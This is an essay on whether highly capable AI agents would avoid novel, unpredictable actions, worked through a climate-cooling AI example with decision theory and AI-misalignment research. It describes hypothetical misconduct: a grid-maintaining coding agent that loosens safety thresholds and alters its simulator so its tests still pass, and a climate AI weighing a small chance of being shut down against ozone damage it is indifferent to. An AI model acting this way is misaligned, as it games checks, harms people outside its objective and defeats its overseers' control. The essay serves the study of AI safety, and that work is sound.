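# Whether capable agents would confine themselves to regimes they can predict

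## What the question is and what it assumes

Every agent that plans ahead relies on some model of the world, and a model gives reliable predictions only within a certain range of conditions, its regime. Within that range the agent can take familiar actions, whose results it predicts well because someone has tried similar ones or because it understands the mechanism. Novel interventions are actions outside that range, where the model has not passed any test. The question is whether a highly capable agent, above all an advanced AI, would choose to take only familiar actions. Capability here means how well an agent predicts, plans and achieves its goals, whatever those goals are. The question belongs to AI safety, though much of the theory behind it comes from economics, and it concerns accidents more than malice. An AI that wants no power for itself could still cause a catastrophe by recklessly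 continuing a task despite the risk of serious harm.

### An AI with the job of cooling the planet

Suppose a government asks an AI to cool the climate and gives it the means to act. The AI can expand established methods, such as replacing coal plants and restoring forests, which work slowly but whose effects are fairly well known. It can also release a new reflective substance into the stratosphere, although it can only partly model the effects. Winds would carry the particles around the globe, and they would stay up for one to two years.

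Researchers face a real version of this choice. Most research on this kind of cooling concerns sulphur dioxide, because volcanic eruptions have already shown its effects. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of it into the stratosphere, and the global climate cooled by about 0.5°C over the next one to two years. The atmospheric scientist Sandro Vattioni (2025), in *Alternative Particles Could Reduce the Side Effects of SAI*, explains that eruptions let researchers check their models against observations. Sulphur's drawbacks are also well studied. The acid droplets it forms damage the ozone layer and warm the stratosphere, which shifts winds and rainfall. Solid particles of calcite, alumina or diamond might cause much less of both, but they do not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so researchers cannot learn from eruptions how they would age, clump together or react with ozone.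 The 2023 conference abstract *Risks and benefits of stratospheric solid particle injection for climate intervention* reports that different assumptions about the particles' chemistry, each based on the available laboratory data, led to drastically different effects on ozone.

Stardust Solutions, a company that has raised $75 million, is already working on the unfamiliar option. In 2026 it published its plans for particles of silica and calcium carbonate. SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* (2026) collected outside experts' reactions. David Keith of the University of Chicago said that the risk of "unknown-unknowns" would certainly be larger than with sulphate. Ali Akherati, who models such particles at the organisation Reflective, pointed out that Stardust had measured the chemistry at room temperature, far from stratospheric conditions. He added that sulphuric acid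 already in the stratosphere would condense on the particles and give them a surface much like that of the droplets they were meant to replace.

Two complications make this a good test case. Sulphur is the better-known substance, but it is only partly familiar, because an eruption is a single pulse and nobody has deliberately kept sulphur in the stratosphere for decades. Caution can also lead to a worse choice. Vattioni worries that the world could settle on sulphur because it is simpler and less uncertain, even if solid particles would have done significantly less harm.

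### Why a very capable agent would still meet surprises

One might think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have no unfamiliar actions left, since it could work out the results of all of them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that it could not. Their main reason is chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in systems such as the weather. Suppose that an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the agent's measurements doubles every $T$ days. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, and that happens after

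$$t^{*} = T \log_2(\Delta / \varepsilon)$$

days. Halving the measurement error buys one more doubling time. Making the measurements a thousand times better buys about ten. No agent can bring $\varepsilon$ to zero, because instruments have finite precision and, at the smallest scales, quantum physics forbids it.

Heninger and Johnson put the limit for weather at about ten days, but that figure now looks too low, or at least too simple. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched what had happened in 2020. Useful skill then lasted 27.5 days. However, the method requires knowing the later weather in advance. The same starting conditions also cut the error of a second AI model by at most 21%, compared with 86% at ten days in GraphCast, so part of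 the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models owe some of their accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast motions, so the models miss the explosive error growth those motions cause. Networks trained on complete data from a simplified chaotic system behaved more like the real system but forecast it about seven times worse. The true limit is unsettled, but few dispute that one exists.

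Chaos aside, a model can fail when conditions leave the range in which it has been tested. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it could not forecast Category 5 storms. This does not hold for every extreme. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) studied temperatures that exceeded the 1979–2017 record for the same place, month and hour. Between 39 and 45% of them were higher than every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts run side by side. For one of the AI ensembles, the share was 9 to 17%. The difference is probably because a record in one place often resembles ordinary weather in another, and Hassanzadeh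 and colleagues note that AI models do learn from similar events in other regions. They cannot do this for a storm stronger than any in their training data. The edge of a regime may therefore differ from the edge of the historical record, which makes it harder to locate.

Other minds pose a separate problem because they react to the agent trying to predict them. Foster and Young (1999), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can never learn to predict one another, even approximately. When a player acts on a prediction, the action gives the opponent information, and the opponent may then change course, making the prediction wrong. The theorem covers particular games between equally rational players, so it does not show that people would be unpredictable to a far more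 capable agent. The philosopher Jenann Ismael's argument in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* does not require equal rationality. A simple machine that does the opposite of whatever it hears predicted will defeat a predictor that knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe, unless the predictor keeps its forecast to itself. An AI that acts on its forecast in public, for example by releasing dust into the stratosphere while governments watch, reveals much of that forecast.

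The best reply to all this, made in the comments under Heninger and Johnson's post, is that an agent that can steer a system need not forecast it. Nobody can predict a pinball many bounces ahead, yet a good player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and avoids the chaotic parts of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post in the same debate, adds that a double pendulum can swing chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright, where its position is easy to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that to steer a system, the controller must be able to push on it in the same way as the disturbances do, and must correct each error before it grows too large.

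The reply seems right, so the limits on prediction give a capable agent a reason to prefer routes on which it can watch the results and adjust, rather than making it weak. The AI in the climate example would be steering if it released a few tonnes of the new particle, measured the results, and then decided whether to release more. Releasing millions of tonnes at once would not be steering, because the particles stay up for a year or two and no later correction could bring them down sooner.

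### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

An agent facing the new particle may have no sound basis for saying how likely the bad outcomes are. The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction between this situation and risk in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes is known, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from statistics, as in insurance, and "uncertainty" for cases in which it is unknown, usually because the situation is too unusual for anyone to collect a group of similar cases. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. Knight also listed ways of coping with it, including the behaviour at issue here, which is directing activity along lines that involve the least uncertainty.

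For risk there is a standard rule of choice. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to the agent, weighted by its probability and added up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(a, s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, $p$ is their probability and $u$ measures how much the agent values the result. Under this rule, the agent should take the action with the highest total. The rule has no special penalty for unfamiliar actions, so if the agent can put a number on every $p(s)$, it should choose an unfamiliar action over a familiar one with a lower total.

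Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, questioned whether people assign probabilities to everything uncertain. He described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One holds 50 of each, and the mixture in the other is unknown. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture.

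No probability can account for that pattern. Let $p$ be the probability someone assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Anyone who maximises expected utility and would rather bet on red from the known urn must believe that $p < 1/2$. If the same person would also rather bet on black from the known urn, then $1 - p < 1/2$, so $p > 1/2$, which is a contradiction. The preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is now called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg's evidence for the pattern was a large number of informal responses, though he also cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that strongly supported it. He noted that a small minority prefer the unknown urn.

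Economists have long argued over how fundamental the distinction is. Ellsberg quotes Kenneth Arrow's remark that Knight's uncertainties seem to have "surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities". Knight himself conceded that the difference has no effect on conduct in a single isolated decision, since a person forms an estimate and acts on it. Others have proposed separate rules for unknown probabilities, such as the maxmin rule, which picks the action whose worst expected result is best. The climate case is also harder than the urn bets, which have only two possible outcomes, both known. With the new particle, nobody can be sure that the list of outcomes is complete, which is what Keith means by "unknown-unknowns".

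Knight also listed the ability to judge the future correctly and the willingness to take chances as separate ways in which people differ. Some people, he wrote, want to be sure, while others seem to prefer uncertainty. If the same separation holds for artificial agents, we could not tell from an agent's skill at prediction alone what it would do when it can no longer predict.

### Three things that "confine itself" can mean

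The claim that a capable agent would confine itself to what it can predict has at least three readings. The agent might avoid actions that could fail to achieve its own goal, avoid actions that could harm others, or avoid actions simply because they are new, however good they look.

Suppose the climate AI's only goal is a lower average temperature, and it can predict the cooling from the new particle to within a tenth of a degree but has no idea what the particle will do to ozone. Ozone loss is then a side effect, meaning a result outside the agent's goal. An agent that protects only its goal will release the particle, because it can predict the one outcome it values. An agent that guards against harm to others will hesitate, and it will also hesitate to use sulphur, because sulphur predictably damages ozone. After careful trials, it might even choose the particle as the less harmful of the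 two. An agent that avoids novelty would choose sulphur based on the volcanic record, and would also refuse to run the trials.

Much of the dispute comes from sliding between these readings. For example, an argument can move from a claim about the agent's goal (a capable agent will not gamble with it) to a claim about novelty (the agent will avoid unpredictable actions) to a claim about harm to others (people near the agent are safe). The conclusion follows only if the goal already includes other people's interests, or if harming them would reliably damage the agent's plans.

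The question also assumes that the agent can tell when an action lies outside its regime, and that some familiar action is good enough to stay with. If the slow methods cannot cool the planet in time, keeping to them means giving up on the task.

### What hangs on the answer

If capable agents stay within regimes they can predict, in a way that protects other people, accidental catastrophe becomes less likely as capability grows, and attention can shift to deliberate misuse and power-seeking AIs. If they do not, reckless agents can do more damage as they become more capable, and people have to restrain them.

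Some people expect a highly capable agent to stick to familiar actions, because unpredictable ones endanger its goals. Others expect it to act boldly anyway, either because it does not care about side effects or because its rivals force it to. A third view is that the agent's choice depends on its values, including its attitude to risk, rather than its intelligence.

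## The view that a capable agent would keep to what it can predict

The best-known argument for this view, the competence objection, began as a reply to stories of AI catastrophe. The argument is that a system clever enough to remake the world would be too clever to ruin it by accident. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science published an extract as *We're told to fear robots*. He was attacking stories in which an AI pursues one simple goal to absurd lengths, such as flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at a set level, or turning people into paper clips because its job is to make paper clips. Pinker thinks such stories are self-refuting. They assume that humans could be gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and that the machine could rearrange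 atoms yet cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

His deeper claim is that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals is intelligence, so engineers do not have to add it. He says the same of working out what a speaker means from the context. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that chased one goal and ignored every other "artificially stupid", and doubts that an advanced society would build one and give it power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly thinks a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing people.

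On this view, the climate AI would know that nobody had tested the new particle's chemistry in the stratosphere, and that a government asking for a cooler planet also wants to keep the ozone layer. It would therefore not use the particle until it knew more.

Pinker's claim about understanding has held up well. Language models correctly interpret his example, "Kill the light", as a request to switch it off. His claim about blunders is weaker, because he also insists that no mind is all-knowing and that a real one has to learn about the world one domain at a time by testing its explanations. If so, an AI could know everything about how particles scatter sunlight and much less about how they affect ozone. A mistake about ozone would then be an expert's mistake at the edge of what anyone knows, rather than an elementary blunder.

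### Who defends it now

The closest recent statement of this view is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, from mistakes, in which the AI does not know that harm will follow. It considers it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself would lead to severe harm, because defences built against attackers should also stop accidents, and people use safety engineering where accidents are the main worry. It treats making AI more capable as a major part of the solution, because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.

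They allow two exceptions. In military use, competition can push people to deploy an AI despite the danger. In scientific research, an AI might invent a harmful technology without realising it. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which an AI might have developed without knowing the risks if scientists had not already warned of them. A new technology is a very clear case of a novel intervention, so the second exception removes much of the reassurance. For cases that need more certainty, the researchers suggest keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings, having a separate system check each action before it takes effect, and deploying in stages, as developers of self-driving cars do. With all three measures, people confine the agent rather than relying on it to confine itself.

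The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also rely on people to screen out unsuitable systems in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with a consequential decision. They argue that organisations routinely test systems before giving them such decisions, so a system without common sense would fail early. They add that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

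Optimists in general seem to rely on arguments of this kind more than on the AI's own caution. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, since updated), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two of the optimists' main arguments in the debate about extinction were that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon, and that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful because it is designed rather than evolved. Neither depends on the AI being careful. The researchers also compared Yann LeCun, an optimist who trusts in gradual development and countermeasures, with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Much of the two men's disagreement was over whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure.

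The testing argument depends heavily on being able to recover from failures. A robot that steals paper clips does little damage before someone switches it off. But an AI's owners cannot learn from low-stakes trials what it would do with its first opportunity to put millions of tonnes of dust into the stratosphere, and they could not take the dust back afterwards.

Decision theory gives better reasons than Pinker's definition of intelligence for the claim that the agent itself would be careful. These reasons apply even to an agent that does not care what people mean.

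### Mistakes cost the agent its own goals

An agent with a long-term goal has to keep running, and it usually needs equipment, money and people willing to work with it. It can lose all of these in a failed gamble. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a machine might resist being switched off because that would make its objectives hard to achieve. By the same reasoning, the machine has a motive to avoid accidents that would destroy it.

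How strong the motive is depends on what the agent stands to lose. Suppose it expects to achieve an amount $W$ by familiar means. A novel action would add $G$ if it worked and would leave the agent with nothing if it failed, and the chance of success is $p$. An agent that cares about the average result should take the action only if $p(W + G) > W$, which means

$$p > \frac{W}{W + G}$$

If $W$ is 100 and $G$ is 20, the action needs a better than 83% chance of working. If $W$ is only 10, it needs just over 33%. So the better an agent is doing by familiar means, the more reason it has to be careful.

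A more capable agent could be right, by its own standards, to take a gamble that a weaker one should refuse. People who think a capable agent would keep to what it can predict tend to assume that greater capability makes an agent more cautious, because it has more to lose. It probably does, but it may also have more to gain from the novel action, and if $W$ and $G$ grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. The agent has also become better at making novel actions succeed, so $p$ goes up and may now exceed the threshold.

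Self-improvement is one case where the argument for caution works. Many writers expect an advanced AI to improve itself because a smarter version would be better at reaching almost any goal. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments about catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib. An AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and may therefore see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains why the AI would count a change of goals as a loss. An AI that wants paper clips can judge a new goal only by its present one, and keeping the present goal nearly always leads to more paper clips. By the same measure, a successor with other goals would be a disaster. Even here, the caution lasts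 only until the AI learns to pass on its goals reliably.

### Waiting can be worth more than acting

An agent that puts off an action it cannot undo keeps the choice open while it learns more. Economists call this benefit option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions about whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

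Suppose that releasing the new particle on a full scale would turn out to be worth either +100 or −60 to the agent, with even odds. If the agent acts now, the expected value is

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-60) = 20$$

Now suppose that by waiting one period the agent can find out which of the two it will be. It will then go ahead only if the news is good, and otherwise it will do nothing and get zero. Results that come a period later count for a little less, say 90% of their value. Waiting is then worth

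$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0) = 45$$

The agent should wait, even though acting now has a positive expected value. The calculation assumes a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average payoff, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The whole advantage of waiting comes from replacing a loss of 60 with a zero.

The result holds even when the agent is impatient or the information is poor. If the trial is perfect, waiting is better as long as a payoff one period later keeps more than 40% of its value. If the trial gives the right answer with probability $q$, and the agent goes ahead only after a favourable answer, waiting is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 \times (100q - 60(1 - q))$, or $72q - 27$. When $q$ is above about 0.65, this is more than the 20 expected from going ahead immediately.

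Waiting helps only if the agent learns something from it. Otherwise, the agent faces the same gamble a period later, now worth only 18, and should have acted at once. The advantage of waiting also shrinks if a rival might take the prize first.

This is a strong argument for delay but a much weaker one for keeping to familiar actions permanently. In the example, the agent that waits still goes ahead half the time. Often the only way to learn about a novel intervention is to try it on a small scale, so an agent that reasons this way would run a small trial that an agent averse to novelty itself would refuse. A more capable agent would probably also wait less, because it would learn faster.

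### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

An agent that compares many plans has a separate reason to distrust the unfamiliar ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected profit. The analysis looks fair, but she is sceptical, and the paper shows that she has good reason to be. Even if the analysts' errors average out, the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated, so whoever picks it will be disappointed on average.

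Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation of how much the highest estimate overstates an option's value. The calculation assumes that every option is really worth zero and every estimate is equally noisy. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With thirty options it is too high by about two, and with a thousand it would be more than three. A more capable agent can think of more plans, so the problem gets worse with capability unless the agent's estimates improve too.

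*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that an agent may choose the best option available and still expect too much from it. The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but the commenter had altered their labels by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label was 60. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label got five fewer coins than the first box held.

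Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent already believed about options of that kind, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. They call this "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest case, the true values of such options are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and the error in the estimate $V$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The corrected estimate is

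$$\hat{v} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, V$$

Noisier estimates shrink further towards zero. A familiar option might have an estimated value of 12 with a standard error of 5, and a novel option an estimated value of 20 with a standard error of 20. If true values have a standard deviation of 10 in both cases, the familiar option keeps 80% of its estimate and comes out at 9.6, while the novel option keeps 20% and comes out at 4. The agent picks the familiar option because the evidence for the novel one is weak. As with option value, this requires no aversion to risk or novelty.

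The conclusion depends heavily on $\tau$. If novel options vary more in their true value, with a standard deviation of 30, the novel option keeps about 69% of its estimate, comes out at roughly 13.8 and wins. The two options tie when the standard deviation for novel ones is about 19. In a correction to some of their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment is generally smaller when the options' true values lie further apart.

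Novel options probably do vary more in value. People have tried the familiar ones and dropped those that went badly, so the remaining ones should be fairly similar. Nobody has filtered the untried options, which probably include both the best and the worst things an agent could do. If so, a good reasoner will sometimes choose the novel option knowing it could turn out badly. With a standard deviation of 30, the novel option has about a 20% chance of having negative value, compared with less than 2% for the familiar one. A risk-neutral agent still chooses the novel option because its average value is higher.

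Assuming that novel options are harmful on average could restore the case for caution. In this example, their average value would have to be below about −14 for the agent to return to the familiar option. That might be true of interventions in the stratosphere, but the agent would need evidence for it, and the optimizer's curse is not evidence for it.

The remedy also works only if the agent knows how unreliable its estimates are. An agent with the original standard deviation of 10 that wrongly believed its error on the novel option was 5 would correct the estimate from 20 to 16 and choose that option.

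### Whose losses count

The payoffs in all of these examples are payoffs to the agent. If the loss of 60 from the new particle falls entirely on people whom the agent's goal leaves out, the particle is worth either 100 or nothing to the agent. Acting at once is then worth 50 and waiting is still worth 45, so the agent goes ahead without running the trial. Correcting for the optimizer's curse would not help these people either, because it would make the agent's estimate of the cooling more accurate but still leave out the damage to ozone. Russell makes the same point in reply to Brooks, writing that a machine may be well aware of the problems it causes, but that they are "none of its concern".

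Better prediction does not close this gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which the agent knows exactly how its environment responds to each course of action, but its goal only approximates what its designers want. The paper proves that under certain conditions such an agent brings about a catastrophe, while one that acted at random would be harmless. One of its illustrations is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If that agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause serious damage. The agent in the model causes the catastrophe without ever leaving the regime it can predict.

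The agent does have reason to avoid harming people who can affect its plans. If the government would shut down the climate AI for damaging the ozone layer, then ozone loss would also threaten the AI's plans, and all the arguments for caution would apply to ozone loss too. But they apply only while the AI expects the government to notice the damage and be able to act.

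## The view that it would act boldly where it cannot predict

People who expect a capable agent to act boldly start from the weakness in the case for caution, which is that the agent counts only its own losses. It needs to predict only what affects its goal. Uncertainty about anything else doesn't hinder it, so it has no reason to avoid or reduce that uncertainty. This argument from indifference applies even to an agent that has no taste for risk and no wish to hurt anyone.

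### Why indifference looks like boldness

Split the result of an action into $x$, the part the agent's goal depends on, and $y$, everything else. For the climate AI, $x$ is the temperature and $y$ includes the ozone layer. Because the agent's values depend only on $x$, its expected utility is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x, y \mid a)\, u(x) = \sum_{x} p(x \mid a)\, u(x)$$

and $y$ drops out. The total is the same whether the new particle leaves the ozone layer alone, destroys half of it, or does something that nobody has thought of.

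It makes no difference if the probabilities are unknown. An agent that follows the maxmin rule judges each option by its worst case, so it would be very wary of a particle that might fail to cool the planet. But its goal doesn't include protecting the ozone layer, so it could be extremely cautious about that goal and still release a particle that might damage the layer.

The agent also has no reason to study the effect on ozone, since no result could change its choice. If it expected the new particle to give a hundredth of a degree more cooling than sulphur, it would pick the particle, and the volcanic record on sulphur's side effects would make no difference.

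The argument covers only uncertainty about things outside the agent's goal. Where the agent is unsure about the cooling itself, option value and the optimizer's curse still give it reasons to hold back. So one would expect it to be bold selectively, testing carefully how well the particle reflects sunlight but not testing what it does to ozone. The people in charge might see the careful trials and wrongly conclude that the agent is careful in general.

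A thought experiment from the online debate about AI safety takes the idea much further. An engineer has to destroy Jupiter by firing an energy beam from an underground cavern up through a tunnel. Strange crystals supply the power, but the direction of the beam depends on how hard he strikes them. He learns to predict the direction with 97% confidence, fires at full power, grazes the tunnel wall and blows up the Earth. Neither shielding nor an off switch helps, because the beam does its damage before anyone can react. He knows how to aim the beam at low power, but low power wouldn't destroy Jupiter. On this view, a superintelligent AI would kill everyone by accident unless someone made it put a lot of effort into sparing them.

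The story proves nothing about AI, as its author admits, and it assumes its conclusion, since anything the beam touches explodes. Indifference alone is much milder, because an agent that doesn't care about the ozone layer has no reason to preserve or destroy it. Getting from indifference to ruin requires some reason why the agent's goal would conflict with what people need.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

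Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify scarcity as such a reason. In their model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of these features. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an unmentioned feature a little and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so it would not have finished optimising.

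Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the overall value is the sum of these four numbers. Users' attention is finite, so the model caps the sum of the numbers' squares at 100. The highest possible value is 20, with 5 for each feature.

Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero. Revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16. There is some spare attention at first, so the ranking can raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being, and the total climbs to about 19.5. After that, every gain reduces diversity and well-being. The features end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of about 14.1. This is lower than the starting total, so judging the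 ranking by its early results would have been misleading.

Scarcity makes the argument from indifference more precise. Of the things the climate AI ignores, it would damage only those that compete with cooling. If the most efficient way to cool the planet depletes ozone, the AI would use it anyway.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that under certain conditions the person's losses grow without limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature missing from the agent's objective must be able to fall far enough. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows why the second condition matters. He imagines a world whose value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and an agent that maximises happiness alone. If both start at 3, the agent lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25.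 If both start at 2, beauty cannot fall below zero, so the agent raises the total from 4 to about 4.25 and people are better off. Neth also objects that the first condition rules out any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although over-optimisation does harm in those cases too.

Neth is right that the theorem doesn't show that leaving something out always makes people worse off. But the lower limit for the ozone layer is no ozone at all, which would be bad enough to make people worse off.

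### An agent that predicts everything and still does harm

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the March 2026 paper with the coding agent that runs an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues examine whether designers could avoid the problem by writing a better objective. The agent in their model knows exactly how its environment responds, but it pursues an objective that only approximates what the designer wants, such as a written rule or a model trained on people's ratings. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

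The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. Contemporary value is the best expected result from a plan chosen with no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. Primordial value is the best expected result when a fully informed agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. If the robot were instead superintelligent and sought camera images that some arbitrary formula scored highly, it might rearrange the whole world to get them. The paper assumes that primordial value is far below contemporary value, and counts a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

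The main theorem gives the least amount of information about the designer's preferences, in bits, that an objective must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\left[ V \log_2 \frac{V}{v} + (1 - V)\log_2 \frac{1 - V}{1 - v} \right]$$

$V$ is the threshold, and $v$ is a number slightly above the primordial value. The best possible outcome is worth 1. For each outcome, a capable agent aiming at it has some average chance of success across the environments it might face, and $p$ is the highest of these averages. $p$ matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be within reach, so the objective has to cover a great many fallbacks.

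The size of this requirement depends on the numbers. If $V$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is small by the standards of AI training. The paper arrives at millions or billions of terabytes because it supposes that specifying a single outcome, such as the whole future record of a company's software, could take terabytes. The bound gets that large only if acceptable outcomes are an extremely small share of all possible ones.

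The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, an agent that learned that a blackout in one city was bad would learn nothing about whether a blackout in another city was bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, but they still assume that the groups are independent of one another. Models trained on human writing generalise far more widely than that, so the theorem probably exaggerates how much designers would have to specify.

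The paper's most useful lesson about familiar and novel actions holds whatever the size of the bound. In the grid example, the objective rewards the agent for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, which might add only one to the outage count.

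The agent is not mistaken about any of this. Loosening a threshold is a familiar action, and the agent can predict exactly what will happen to its score. The people who depend on the electricity would be no safer if the agent refused every action it could not predict.

#### Limiting capability by the right amount

An agent can be useful if its behaviour falls between random, which is harmless in the paper's model, and strongly optimised. Suppose the designer keeps the agent close to the best of the uninformed plans and lets the objective pull it away only gently. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the objective contains about the designer's preferences, some objective and some strength of pull give a better result than the contemporary value, as long as some of the uninformed plans sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

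The law guarantees that a right amount exists but gives no method for finding it. The website's right amount was a total of about 19.5, but its own objective gave no sign of this, since revenue and engagement kept rising past that point.

Whether random behaviour is safe also depends on the environment. Assuming that it is safe is reasonable for a coding agent whose changes need someone's approval, but much less reasonable for a climate AI that a government has already supplied with aircraft and millions of tonnes of dust.

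#### A better definition of catastrophe

The March definition measured disaster by what a supremely capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is part of what the debate is about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call their earlier approach problematic for this reason and propose two new reference points. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as one in which every possible state of the world is equally likely at each moment. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

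$$V_{\text{agent}} \leq V_{\text{base}} - \eta\,(V_{\text{base}} - V_{\text{orth}})$$

A robot that knocks over a vase scores only slightly below the baseline, so $\eta$ is close to zero. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has undone all the advantages that people's actual situation has over an arbitrary one. In a worked example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scored 3.9 would have undone half of those advantages.

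The paper's main example is Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no city, which is a disaster for a player who has spent years building one. It would also almost certainly not contain the city that player would hate most, perhaps one in which every building looks like a giant spider. The definition therefore distinguishes the damage done by an indifferent agent from the worse damage a malicious one would do.

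It also covers advantages that nobody built. People need oxygen and an ozone layer because they evolved with both. An agent that changes the atmosphere with no regard for people has many more ways to make it worse for them than better.

### Does the harm come back to the agent?

One objection is that the agent has to live in the world it damages. This objection is fairly strong in the grid example. A coding agent needs electricity, and a blackout could shut it down, so an agent with long-term plans would probably avoid crossing those thresholds. The objection is weak in the ozone example, because ultraviolet radiation doesn't harm software.

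An agent may still fear what people will do when they find out, but that fear can be too weak to stop it. Suppose the climate AI expects to achieve 100 if it carries on with sulphur, and that the new particle would add 10. There is a 5% chance that the government will discover the ozone damage and shut the AI down before it achieves anything. The expected value of releasing the particle is then $0.95 \times 110 = 104.5$, which is more than 100, so the AI releases it. The number of people harmed affects this calculation only if greater harm makes a shutdown more likely.

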